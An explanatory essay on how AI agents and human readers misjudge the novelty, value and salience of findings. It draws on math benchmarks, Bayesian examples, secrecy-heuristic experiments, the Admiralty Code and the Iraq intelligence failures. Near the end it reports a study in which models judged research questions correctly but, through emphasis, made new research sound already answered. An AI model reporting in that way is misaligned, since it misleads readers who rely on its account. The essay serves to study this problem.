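# Why AI agents misjudge the novelty and value of what they find

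## What does it mean to misjudge a finding?

An AI agent is an AI system that works towards a goal over many steps with little human oversight, using tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a company's file store. People use agents to search literature, code, data and documents, and the agents often finish by reporting what they found and how much it matters. A finding is a claim that an agent reports as the result of its own search, analysis or experiment. An agent misjudges a finding when it presents the finding as newer or more important than it is, or when it treats a strong finding as routine. Either error is hard for readers to catch, because they rarely repeat the search and have little besides the report to go by.

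Definitions of an agent differ from field to field. For a survey of 30 deployed products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, required an agent to have four properties: it does most of the work without continuous input from the user, it pursues a broad goal by breaking it into smaller ones, it acts on its surroundings through tools, and it handles loosely worded tasks of more than one kind. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, add that an agent may delegate tasks to other agents, so the system that writes a report may be summarising what a different system found. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of systems that search and write at length, sets a higher bar for research than for writing a report, because research must produce new knowledge and therefore needs a mechanism for judging novelty. An agent that lacks this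 mechanism can still call a finding new in its report.

### Four questions in one sentence

Suppose a report opens with the line "Our analysis uncovered a serious and previously unreported flaw." The finding has four separate properties. Its credibility is how likely it is to be true. Its novelty is whether the flaw was previously unknown. Its value is how much the flaw matters. Its salience is how prominent the report makes it through order, headline, length, wording and repetition, and here the report makes it prominent by putting it first. A report can headline a flaw that is real but already well known, or one that is new but trivial.

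The difference between a finding's truth and its importance is clearest in mathematics, where a computer can settle the question of truth by itself. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* presents a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so an accepted proof is correct. Because the problems were open, the literature held no complete solution to copy. But a correct and original proof may still be unimportant. To judge importance, Bloom went through 652 open problems by hand and asked whether a solution, had a human produced it, would merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. He calls the result a very personal and subjective judgment.

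Bloom had a reason to choose the important problems in advance. Many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved earlier were obscure. Mathematicians had forgotten them until Bloom's website listed them, and they were solved by straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Those solutions were correct and, in the plain sense, new, but most of them mattered little. A few others settled famous questions, including the unit distance conjecture, and Bloom considers these a watershed. The headline "AI solves open Erdős problem" would be accurate for both kinds. Choosing the problems in advance at least prevents people from deciding that a problem is important only after it has been solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page that tracks the benchmark, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, with or without AI.

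Other benchmarks divide the questions differently. OEIS Open also uses Lean to check proofs of its 492 conjectures about integer sequences, but Adamczewski and Bloom describe the conjectures' mathematical significance as uncertain. In the second round of First Proof, thirty expert referees read 39 written solutions and judged novelty, exposition and the accuracy of citations as well as correctness. This makes the verdicts more nuanced but also subjective. For a companion set of open problems, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes tiers of significance based on mathematicians' opinions, and nobody has found a way to assess significance with a proof checker.

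### New to whom?

Novelty is always relative to someone or something. In the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that, as far as anyone can tell, nobody has had before. A child who works out something that has been in textbooks for years is, in Boden's view, no less creative for that, but a historian of science would not record the achievement.

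Findings by AI agents need a third reference point because the agent and its reader are different parties. A finding can be new to the reader, new to the model (absent from its training data and from what it has read during the task), or new to the published record. If an agent derives a theorem from scratch that was published in 1962, the theorem may be new to the model and the reader, but it isn't new to the record. "We discovered that..." can mean any of these, and a reader will usually take it to mean new to the record.

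Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a finding is new to the model. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao on how far the existing literature "contaminates" a solution. At one extreme, the model reproduces a solution from its training data. Closer to the other, it recombines known results and techniques in a way that can amount to legitimate research. Even a famous open problem may need only a small change to an existing method, one that everyone had missed, and experts can take some time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of old ones.

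Judging whether a finding is new also involves choosing which earlier work to compare it with. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, made this choice explicit when they tested novelty checks, the components of automated research systems that are supposed to filter out old ideas. They took 100 recent machine-learning papers and had a language model disguise each one as a new research proposal, at four levels from a change of voice to a complete restructuring. They then gave each check a pool of up to 20 papers to compare the proposal with. The right answer for the same proposal is "not new" if the pool includes the source paper and "new" if the researchers remove it.

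A real agent can compare a finding only with what its search retrieved. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026), which describes a system that proposes scientific laws from papers, limits its claims to "qualified novelty", meaning novelty with respect to the roughly 66 to 71 papers that the system retrieved for a query. A law that passes this test is probably absent from those papers but may still appear in one that the system didn't retrieve. Writers can easily drop the qualifier when they move the result from a methods section to a summary.

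Novelty is a property of individual claims more than of whole pieces of work. Liu and colleagues collected 160 conference submissions in which a reviewer had identified a contribution that an earlier paper had already established. The conference accepted 62 of them anyway. Most good papers repeat something, so labeling an entire analysis "novel" or "known" is too coarse. Liu and colleagues note that even human annotators often disagree about novelty at that level.

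### What a finding is worth

Boden thought that nobody could say how many meanings "valuable" has, and that values vary between cultures and groups. Decision theory has a narrower, calculable definition, in which the value of a finding is how much it improves a reader's decision.

For example, a buyer might be deciding whether to sign with a supplier. The buyer gains 40 (in thousands of dollars) if the supplier delivers and loses 100 if it fails. The buyer estimates a 20% chance of failure, so signing is worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = +12 on average. Walking away is worth 0, so the buyer intends to sign. An agent then searches private files and public records and returns two documents.

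How far each document should move the buyer depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that document if the supplier will fail divided by the probability of seeing it if the supplier won't. To update, the buyer converts the probability of failure into odds, multiplies by the ratio and converts the result back into a probability. A 20% chance corresponds to odds of 0.25.

One document is a confidential memo in which a manager complains about late shipments. Its likelihood ratio is 1.2, because managers write such memos at failing suppliers only slightly more often than at sound ones. The odds of failure rise to 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3, a 23% chance, and signing is still worth about +8. The buyer signs, as before, so the memo is worth nothing for this decision.

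The other document is a public court filing by an unpaid creditor, with a likelihood ratio of 4. It raises the odds of failure to 1, a 50% chance, so the expected value of signing is now 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 100 = −30. The buyer doesn't sign and avoids an expected loss of 30, so the filing is worth 30. But if the buyer already knew of the filing, they had started at 50% and decided against signing, so reporting it adds nothing.

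So a finding must be new to the reader to have value, but it need not be new to the record. The filing, which anyone could read, saved 30, while the memo, which no outsider had seen, saved nothing. A reader who takes secrecy as a sign of quality, which psychologists call the secrecy heuristic, would rank the memo higher. Credibility doesn't explain the difference either, since the memo may be authentic and entirely true. But if the filing might concern a different company with a similar name, that doubt moves its likelihood ratio towards 1 and reduces its value.

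This buyer should stop wanting to sign once the chance of failure passes 40/140, or about 29%. Getting there from 20% takes a likelihood ratio of 1.6, and anything weaker doesn't change the decision on its own. But three independent memos with a ratio of 1.2 each multiply to about 1.7, which is enough to change it, so a finding with no value alone may still deserve a line in the report. Value also depends on the reader. A second buyer who stands to gain only 28 from the same contract would begin with an expected value of +2.4, and one such memo would lower that to about −1.5, so the memo is worth 1.5 to this buyer.

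The value of a finding also differs from the value of looking for it. Suppose creditors file such suits against 40% of the suppliers that fail and 10% of those that deliver, which would give a ratio of 4. Before the search, the chance of finding a filing is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 16%, so the search is worth 0.16 × 30 = 4.8. Most such searches find no filing and leave the agent with nothing notable to report, but they are still worth making if they cost less than 4.8.

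Many findings, especially scientific ones, don't bear on any single decision. Their value lies in how they affect later choices about what to study, build or fund, and somebody has to estimate it. Answering Bloom's question about the high-level journal requires such an estimate. It is less exact than the supplier sum, but it is still a judgment about what other people would do with the result.

An agent could misjudge salience in the supplier report even if every sentence were true. It could open with the memo, under a heading about internal concerns at the supplier, give it three paragraphs, and list the court filing in an appendix. A hurried buyer would read only the first page and sign without seeing the filing.

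### Ratings that rank well and ratings that mean what they say

When an agent or a reviewer puts numbers on these judgments, the numbers can have poor calibration or poor discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the stated thing turns out to be true. Discrimination is the ability to rate findings that deserve high ratings above those that don't. Medical statisticians use both ideas. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* describes a well-calibrated model as one where 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% go on to have the event, and a model with good discrimination as one that puts patients in the right order.

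Suppose 10 of 100 findings are new to the published record. One judge gives each new finding a 90% chance of being new and each of the others 60%. This judge discriminates perfectly, because every new finding ranks above every old one, but rates all 100 as more likely new than not. A second judge gives every finding a 10% chance, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose which ones to read. People can show the second judge's pattern when they forecast their own performance. *Metacognition about the past and future* points out that someone who states their average success rate before every trial may be well calibrated overall and still miss the differences between trials.

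The damage from poor calibration depends on what the reader does next. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* gives an example in which the predicted risks are 7% and 1% but the observed risks are 70% and 10%. The predictions rank the risks correctly, but if these were failure risks for two suppliers, the buyer above would sign with both, and the contract with the riskier one would be worth −58. Researchers nevertheless check calibration far less often than discrimination, according to *Calibration*, a paper on clinical prediction. Good calibration doesn't guarantee usefulness either. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, on the diagnosis of appendicitis, treats whether acting on a prediction does more good than harm as a separate question. The memo's 23%, for example, may be exactly the right probability without changing what the reader does.

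When a report only promotes some findings and leaves others out, one can count its errors. *Analysis of noise and bias errors in intelligence information systems* did this for analysts who scored intelligence reports from 1 to 5. The researchers computed reference scores from a scenario they had created. If a report deserved a 4 or 5, it counted as a hit when the analyst also scored it 4 or 5, and as a miss when the analyst scored it 3 or less. A false alarm was a high score for a minor report. Either count is not very informative alone, because an agent can avoid every miss by headlining everything and every false alarm by headlining nothing. Scoring formulas such as the Brier score penalise poor calibration and poor discrimination together.

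### Models that rate other models' work

Rating findings by hand is slow, so developers give much of the work to other models. An LLM judge is a large language model (an AI model trained on large amounts of text) prompted to rate or compare pieces of work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats: the judge scores one answer, picks the better of two, or rates an answer against a reference. A reward model is a model trained on preferences or outcomes to score outputs, and developers often use its scores to train another model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's preferences to shift a language model towards outputs they rate more highly. In the usual sequence, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers teach a language model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to people's choices between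 answers, and then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model.

Whether a finding is new depends on what had already been found, and whether it is valuable depends on what the reader already knew and was about to do. An LLM judge that receives only the report has none of this information, except for any earlier findings in its training data. Early evidence for LLM judges was encouraging, but it concerned which answer people preferred, and they could judge that from the text alone. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which proposed the method for evaluating chatbots, found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another.

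## Do people overvalue information that is secret or hard to get?

Human readers, like an LLM judge that sees only the report, often can't check a finding, so they look for signs of quality. One sign is how the author got the finding, such as from a confidential source or after months of searching. Experiments on students and members of the public show that people tend to rate the same information more highly when they believe it is or was secret. Two small experiments with professional intelligence analysts, who also saw ratings of the information's quality, found no clear effect. Part of the preference may be justified, because secret information is sometimes better. The experiments relevant to information that was merely hard to get used poems, paintings and armour.

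### Experiments with secret labels

*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014), the paper that gave the heuristic its name, reports three experiments on judgments about US foreign policy. The experiments used a matched-label test, which keeps a finding the same, changes only what readers learn about how it was obtained, and measures the change in its rating.

In one experiment, 97 Americans from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, played State Department advisers and said whether the United States should support each of four foreign politicians running for office. For each politician they read one favourable fact and one unfavourable fact, for example that he had handled a border dispute well but seemed to be a crook. Some participants learned that the unfavourable fact was classified and the favourable one widely available, and others learned the reverse. According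 to *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), a press article about the research, the average recommendation on a 5-point scale was mildly negative (2.53) when the unfavourable fact was secret and neutral (3.01) when the favourable one was.

The researchers switched both labels at once, so we can't tell from the gap of 0.48 whether secrecy added weight to one fact or publicity took weight from the other. Secrecy can also change what a fact means. If evidence of a politician's corruption is still hidden, a scandal may break after the United States has given its support, whereas voters have already had time to react to corruption that is public. An adviser could reasonably give the hidden corruption more weight without believing the evidence for it was better.

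The experiment with policy papers avoids some of these problems because the researchers asked directly about quality. Fifty-six undergraduates at the University of Colorado read two papers, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president. Both concerned a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru. They were real documents from 1995, as the researchers explained in their New York Times opinion article, *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* Each student saw a "declassified" stamp on only one of the papers, which implied that the other had always been public.

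Richey's blog post about the research, *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (2013), gives average quality ratings of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information, on a scale from 1 to 11. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. The press article gives a larger difference for the NSC paper alone, which scored 8 with the stamp and 6.89 without it.

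These figures suggest the effect was uneven. If 7.46 and 6.93 are averages over both papers, and the two groups of students were about the same size, then the State Department paper scored roughly 6.9 as a secret document and 7.0 as a public one. The stamp would have made almost no difference to that paper's score, and the NSC paper would account for the whole effect. Perhaps students thought an NSC document was more likely to contain real secrets. With 56 students and two papers, the difference could also be due to chance.

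The remaining experiment also used an NSC document, so it confirms the effect for the kind of document where it was already strongest. Travers and colleagues found that people again rated the document more highly when it was labelled secret, and that they thought better of other people's decisions when those decisions were based on secret information. In a comment under the blog post, Richey reports a correlation of 0.41 between ratings of the information and ratings of the decision, with a p-value of 0.003, which implies a sample of about 50 people. Labelling evidence secret may therefore make people think more highly of whatever is based on it. The correlation alone can't establish this, since generous raters would score both the information and the decision highly.

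Travers and colleagues suggested several sources for the habit. Secret information is sometimes better, especially in competitive settings. For example, an investor can profit from a fact about a company only while few others know it. People also learn from gossip that secrets tend to be interesting, and governments encourage everyone else to value secrets by treating them as valuable. The investment example is a good reason to prefer some secrets. Gossip and official behaviour are weaker reasons, because a secret can be interesting without being useful, and an agency can guard information that isn't worth guarding.

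The researchers applied the idea to the National Security Agency, whose bulk collection of phone and internet data became public in 2013. In a passage reprinted in *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013), they argued that a surveillance programme's secrecy may lead the public to assume that it gathers valuable information. This is plausible, but none of the experiments measured opinions about surveillance. One of Schneier's readers raised a problem that applies to the experiments themselves. Officials may write more frankly in papers they expect to stay secret, in which case a "declassified" stamp gives the reader a real reason to trust the paper more.

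### When is a preference for secrets a mistake?

Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer known for his work on the psychology of intelligence analysis, made a more general version of this objection in the comments under Richey's post. He asked for evidence that people are wrong to trust secret information more, and why anyone should assume that a classified report on an event is no more accurate than a newspaper's account of it. Kristan Wheaton, who teaches intelligence analysis, replied that the experiments didn't depend on which kind of report is more accurate. People had judged the same information to be more reliable when they thought it was secret, and Wheaton considered this a bias whatever the information's actual reliability. Heuer answered that a bias is a systematic error, so calling the preference a bias would require showing that unclassified information is more likely to be correct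 than classified information.

Bayes' rule, which the buyer in the supplier example used to update on each document, shows that both positions need correcting. A hypothetical archive holds 1,000 intelligence reports whose accuracy investigators later established. Half come from reliable sources, which are right 80% of the time, and half from unreliable sources, which are right 40% of the time. Officials classified 300 of the 500 reports from reliable sources and 100 of the 500 from unreliable ones.

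| | Secret reports | Public reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable sources | 240 of 300 accurate (80%) | 160 of 200 accurate (80%) |
| Unreliable sources | 40 of 100 accurate (40%) | 160 of 400 accurate (40%) |
| All sources | 280 of 400 accurate (70%) | 320 of 600 accurate (53%) |

Suppose a reader takes a report from this archive and knows nothing about its source. Before seeing the label, the reader should put the chance that it is accurate at 60%, or odds of 1.5. Of the 600 accurate reports, 46.7% are secret, compared with 30% of the 400 inaccurate ones. The likelihood ratio of a "secret" label is therefore 0.467/0.3, or about 1.56, which raises the odds to 2.33, a 70% chance. A "public" label lowers the chance to 53%.

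This reader is right to treat two identically worded reports differently because of their labels. Wheaton's reply leaves out this possibility. Participants in a matched-label test read the same words but have different evidence, because the label is also evidence. How good that evidence is depends on how people assign labels.

Heuer's test can also miss overvaluation. Suppose a second reader sees the same label and puts the chance of accuracy at 90%. Secret reports are more accurate in this archive, so the reader is right to trust them more and passes Heuer's test, but the estimate is 20 percentage points too high. In the terms used for ratings, this reader may discriminate well between reports but be badly calibrated.

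The table also shows that the label should stop mattering once a reader knows whether the source is reliable. The chance that a report is accurate is then 80% for a reliable source and 40% for an unreliable one, whether the report is secret or public, so the label's likelihood ratio is 1. In this archive the label is informative only because officials classified more of the reports from reliable sources.

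Once a reader knows how reliable a source is and how well other evidence supports its claim, a real secrecy label should usually add little information. What it does add could count for or against the report. Secrecy may make officials franker, but it also gives outsiders fewer chances to correct a document, and an adversary who wants to mislead an agency may choose a channel that the agency regards as privileged.

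Labels also become less informative when officials use them too freely. If the officials in the example classified 300 reports from unreliable sources instead of 100, secret reports would be accurate only 60% of the time, no more often than the archive as a whole. A reader who still expected 70% would be overconfident. Another commenter on the blog wrote that a preference for secrets may have started as a sensible rule and become misleading through overclassification. According to the press article, people classify documents partly to make them look more important, which would make overclassification worse.

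By this standard, the experiments of Travers and colleagues show that a secret label raises people's ratings, but not that it makes the ratings less accurate. The 11-point quality scale has no correct answers, and nobody knows how much better the classified papers of 1995 were than the public ones, so we can't tell whether half a point is too much extra credit for a "declassified" stamp. To answer Heuer, researchers would need reports whose accuracy they could establish independently. They could then compare how much the label changes readers' estimates with how much it should. An easier alternative is to give readers good information about source and credibility and see whether the label still has an effect.

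### What a classification label can reveal

How strongly a real classification label indicates quality depends on why officials apply it, and one common reason is unrelated to quality. Reason's *A Rationale for Open Secrets* summarises an argument by Joseph Weisberg, a former CIA employee who was taught that information is classified when it involves sources or methods. Even a well-known fact, such as that intelligence officers often pose as diplomats, can be classified if confirming it would make operations harder. A label applied for this reason indicates that disclosure would cause trouble, but it doesn't guarantee that the information is secret or new.

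Other officials think that information should be classified according to how useful it is. *An Argument for Open Source Intelligence Secrecy* (Aftergood, 2008) reports the view of Jennifer Sims, a former State Department intelligence official. She argued that if analysis gives policymakers an advantage in their decisions, it is sensitive and agencies should withhold it, even if it draws only on legally accessible sources. Under her rule, a secret label would be a fairly good sign of value, because officials would apply it to whatever had proved helpful. Readers could infer little from the label about how the information was obtained, since all of the underlying material could be public.

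An essay in War on the Rocks also argues that officials and their advisers are more willing to speak frankly to people in power when they can do so in private. That is a reason to trust a secret memo about what an official really thinks, but much less of a reason to trust it on how many aircraft Belarus has for sale, because a frank official can be mistaken.

Secrecy may also be more directly connected to novelty than to truth. A secret fact is more likely than a public one to be new to the reader, and a finding must be new to the reader to have value. But secrecy helps readers judge novelty only before they see the information, because afterward they can tell whether they already knew it.

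A reader who sees only the word "secret" can't tell which of these reasons for classification applied. A document classified to protect its source deserves a different response from one classified because it informed a decision. Someone who gives every secret document the same extra credit will overrate some and possibly underrate others.

### Analysts and the Admiralty Code

Many intelligence reports come with explicit ratings, so analysts often don't have to guess a source's quality from a secrecy label. The best-known system is the Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO still uses. A letter rates the reliability of the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number rates the credibility of the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F means that the source's reliability cannot be judged,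 and 6 means that the information's truth cannot be judged. A report rated B3, for example, comes from a usually reliable source and is possibly true.

The person who assigns the code should judge the source and the information independently. A good source can pass on a doubtful rumour (A4), and a poor source can report something that others have confirmed (E1). In practice, people mostly choose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, and they seem to use the source's reputation to judge the information. Readers of the codes aren't very consistent either. In 1975, Samet asked US Army captains to choose between pairs of codes in one task and to give each code a probability in another. In a third of cases, the captains' probabilities were tied or contradicted their choices.

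Neither scale measures novelty or value, but novelty can affect both ratings. Older NATO guidance reserved the 6 for information so new that it couldn't be compared with a target's known behaviour. A completely new source gets an F because it has no record. A surprising report from an unknown source is therefore rated F6, whether it is trivial or the most important report of the year.

Because the code rates both source reliability and credibility, it allows the easier test of Heuer's objection. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in two experiments, reported in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*. Professional analysts judged how likely information was to be accurate. The cases covered every combination of the six levels of source reliability and the six levels of credibility, each in a classified and an unclassified version. The researchers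 could therefore see whether classification alone changed the judgment for each combination.

Neither experiment found a significant effect of classification. This is consistent with the Bayes' rule argument above that the label should add little once a reader has the ratings. But the two experiments had only 57 analysts in total, so they could have missed a small preference for classified information.

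If analysts largely ignore a secret label when they have better information, supplying that information is one way to reduce the label's influence. Readers who see a label but no ratings, as the students did, have less to go on. But the ratings may not explain the different results, because the students also were not professionals and judged the quality of whole documents.

Mandel and colleagues also found that analysts gave less consistent answers when the letter and number conflicted, as in A5 or E1. That result is now doubtful because the study's measure of error favours extreme answers, which reports with matching ratings tend to receive. The pattern disappeared when researchers rescored the data with a different measure.

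The rescoring was part of a 2025 paper whose main experiment involved 74 analysts, 52 Canadian and 22 British. The analysts saw only the codes, not actual reports, and were asked to imagine that all the information was top secret. Since secrecy never varied, the experiment can't show whether it matters, but it does show how credibility ratings affect other judgments. For each code, the analysts estimated from 0 to 100 how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with that code would be, and how likely they would be to use it.

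Better ratings on either scale raised all four estimates, including the estimate of how informative the information would be. Some of this is reasonable, because a doubtful finding is worth less. But the analysts had no content to assess, and A1 information might be a well-confirmed fact that everybody in the office already knows. On average, the analysts gave their highest estimates for informativeness, the quality that is hardest to judge from the codes, and their lowest for accuracy.

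The wording of the question also changed which rating mattered more. When asked about accuracy, analysts slightly preferred an unreliable source's confirmed report (E1) to a reliable source's improbable one (A5). When asked how trustworthy the same information was, they preferred A5. The word "trustworthy" seems to have turned their attention to the source, even though the question was about the information. For all four codes tested (A1, A5, E1 and E5), the analysts' estimates of accuracy predicted how likely they were to use the information, while informativeness predicted it only for E1. A second experiment with 175 members of the public produced broadly similar ratings, so training in the code probably doesn't explain the pattern.

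Analysts use the Admiralty Code to rate how believable a report is, not how important it is. An analyst who treats the rating as a measure of importance will give a true but minor report more attention than it deserves.

### Open sources and the cost of secrets

People in intelligence agencies were complaining about a preference for secrets long before the experiments. In *Reexamining the Distinction Between Open Information and Secrets*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Mercado (2005) argued that too many policymakers and intelligence officers mistake secrecy for intelligence and assume that information acquired covertly is better. He thought open sources are often as good as classified ones or better, even on difficult subjects such as terrorism, the spread of weapons and counterintelligence, and that secrets cost far more to obtain.

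Mercado makes the claim that Heuer asked for, that the preference leads people astray. But he supports it with professional testimony, which is better evidence of his colleagues' attitudes than of how often secret and open reports turn out to be right. He also advocates open sources, so he may remember their successes more readily than their failures. Well-known failures of secret sources don't settle the matter either. The mistaken reporting on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war shows that secret sources can be badly wrong, but analysts may have believed them for many reasons besides their secrecy.

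His point about cost is easier to defend because it doesn't require open sources to be better. In the supplier example, a search for court filings was worth $4,800 before anyone had made it. If a covert search had the same chance of finding equally useful information but cost $10,000, the buyer should choose the public search. The covert search would have to be worth more than $10,000 to justify its cost. An agency that ranks sources by the quality of their best reports, without subtracting what it paid for them, will spend too much on secrets.

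Once the agency has the information, what it cost to get no longer affects its value. A filing that saves the buyer 30 is worth the same whether it came from a public website or a risky operation. High cost may have been a sign of value earlier, if managers approve expensive operations only when they expect important results, but the agency can now read the document and see whether they were right. People who have paid a lot for information may find this hard to accept, particularly if they must justify the expense to someone else.

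### Effort as a sign of quality

Secret information is usually also hard to get, so a preference for secrets could partly be a preference for information that took effort. Psychologists call the use of effort as a sign of quality the effort heuristic. The name comes from *The Effort Heuristic* by Kruger and colleagues (2004), who asked people to rate a poem, paintings and a suit of armour. They varied how long the maker had supposedly taken, such as 4 or 18 hours for the poem. People gave higher ratings to work they believed had taken longer.

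In the armour experiment, some participants saw a clear image of the armour and others a blurred one. The stated effort had more influence on those who saw the blurred image, as one would expect if people use effort as a substitute for evidence they lack. Doing so would be sensible if effort were a good substitute. By analogy, effort should have the most influence on readers of research or intelligence who can't assess the findings themselves. The analogy is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it, since the quality of armour, unlike the truth of a report, is partly a matter of taste.

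The basic effect is also less certain than it once seemed. Ziano and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiments with the poem and the paintings and got mixed results. People may use effort as a sign of quality only in some settings, or the original effects may have been larger than they would be in most samples. In either case, mentioning hard work may not reliably improve a finding's rating.

Results may be mixed partly because people hold more than one theory about effort. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of Great Art and Untalented Artists*, showed that people's judgment of a painting that took a long time depends on which theory comes to mind. People tend to judge it better if they are thinking that good art takes effort, but can judge it worse if they are thinking that good art takes talent, because a talented artist should have needed less time.

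Readers who see "after three months of searching, we found..." in a report might infer that the search was thorough, or that the searchers didn't know where to look. Which they infer may depend on the preceding sentence. The preference for secrets appears more stable than these inferences, at least in the three experiments by Travers and colleagues, but those all concerned foreign policy, where people can easily explain why secrets would be valuable.

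Effort is an ambiguous sign of a finding's quality. Time spent checking sources or repeating an analysis makes a finding more credible, but time spent looking for something striking can make it less so. Suppose a researcher tests 20 patterns, none of them real, using a method that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. If the researcher then reports only the test that found a pattern, a reader who takes the long search as a good sign will become more confident in the finding when they should become less confident.

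Difficulty may be better evidence of novelty, because fewer people have probably found a fact that was hard to find. But a fact can also be hard to find because nobody had a reason to look for it, as with many of the forgotten Erdős problems that AI systems solved early on.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether intelligence analysts give more weight to a report because it was hard to obtain. The case that they do rests on testimony such as Mercado's and on the studies of poems and art. The testimony can't separate the effect of effort from that of secrecy, because covertly acquired information usually involves both. An experiment could separate them by giving analysts the same report in four versions, varying the stated source (open or secret) and the stated time spent obtaining it (an hour or three months). If every version had the same Admiralty rating, neither detail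 should much change how accurate analysts think the report is. Researchers can run a similar test on AI agents by changing only the stated effort behind a finding.

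## How can a report make a finding look more important than it is?

A report can exaggerate a finding even when its author has weighed every fact correctly. Readers judge a finding's importance partly from the headline, how often the report repeats it, how many sources seem to support it and how firmly the author states it.

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies judged that the country had biological weapons, probably had chemical stockpiles and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Investigators later found no evidence of biological stockpiles, substantial chemical ones or any attempt to revive the nuclear programme after 1991. A presidential commission, the Silberman-Robb commission (2005), examined how the agencies had reached and communicated their judgments. It was especially critical of the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles the president receives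 each morning. In a letter to the president, the commission wrote that "attention-grabbing headlines and repetition of questionable data" had overstated the case against Iraq.

### The President's Daily Brief

The titles of articles in the brief were sometimes more alarming than the articles themselves. Titles have no space to express doubt, and short articles have little, so the commission suggested neutral titles of two or three words, such as "North Korea".

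The brief's staff also kept returning to the same topics, favouring the day's most urgent issues and whatever had interested the president last time. The commission thought that a run of short news items affects readers differently from one long article with the same information, because the long article can explain how the reports are related. A run of items from a single source can look like growing confirmation.

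Readers added to the repetition. When a senior official asked for more on a subject, the answer typically went out in the same format as the original article. Other officials then saw a large volume of reporting and could conclude that the subject was important, although much of it only answered one colleague's questions. This could happen even if every answer was accurate.

Some articles attributed information to several sources without making clear that it relied very heavily on one of them. In the wider record on Iraq, almost everything the agencies believed about the country's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities came from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up.

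The brief's articles often didn't explain the doubts behind a judgment, and some used information from a source months after an official notice had identified him as a fabricator. Serious doubts about Curveball emerged before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the United Nations, but nobody told Powell, who was trying to remove questionable material from the speech. The commission concluded that the brief likely conveyed "a greater sense of certainty about analytic judgments than warranted" (Conclusion 22).

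The commission also found that officials passed trivial items about terrorism upward so that no one could later accuse them of having ignored something. One official complained that agencies were preparing for the next 9/11 Commission instead of the next 9/11. Senior readers then have to find the serious warnings among the trivia.

Longer reports had different problems. A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies, and the October 2002 estimate on Iraq ran to 90 pages, almost twice the usual length. Conclusion 23 was that this length encouraged policymakers to rely on the opening Key Judgments, which carried fewer caveats. The length also suggested that plenty of evidence supported those judgments. The same conclusion criticised phrases such as "most agencies believe", which can hide the fact that the dissenting agency knows the subject best. Officials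 who had read months of confident daily articles may also have read more confidence into the estimate than it was meant to convey.

The commission saw only a limited selection of the daily articles and had to infer how they had affected readers. The Iraq case also doesn't separate errors in reporting from errors in judgment, because the analysts were wrong about the weapons as well. The commission found no sign that the analysts had distorted the evidence, and believed that they had told the president what they thought was true. But a senior intelligence officer said policymakers were sometimes surprised when longer, in-depth reports gave a different view from the brief, which points to a problem with the reporting in particular.

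*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) separated judgment from reporting more cleanly, though it found the opposite error. The test used 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers that appeared after the models were trained. Six models answered an ordinary request about whether anyone had studied each question, and separately gave a yes-or-no verdict based on the same literature. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. For the other five models, the gap between these two rates was 30 to 62 percentage points.

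Most of the unclear answers acknowledged that the question was open, but they misled by describing related work as if it had already answered most of it. In one case, GPT-6 Sol answered "Yes—substantially" but, when asked for a separate verdict, put the chance that an earlier study existed at 30%. Other models classified the answers, so the exact size of the gap depends on what they counted as a plain answer. But a model can evidently judge a question correctly and still give the wrong impression through emphasis.

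### One source counted four times

Suppose a buyer puts the chance that a supplier will fail at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A source then reports financial trouble. The report has a likelihood ratio of 3, so the odds rise to 3 to 9, a 25% chance. Three more reports arrive, but they only repeat the first source, so the chance should stay at 25%. A buyer who treats the four reports as independent multiplies the odds by 3 each time, and the estimate rises to 50%, then 75%, then 90%.

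In the earlier example, the buyer gains 40 if the supplier delivers and loses 100 if it fails. Signing the contract is therefore worth +5 if the chance of failure is 25%, and −86 if it is 90%. A buyer who believed the 90% figure would turn down a contract worth signing because of one source with modest evidence.

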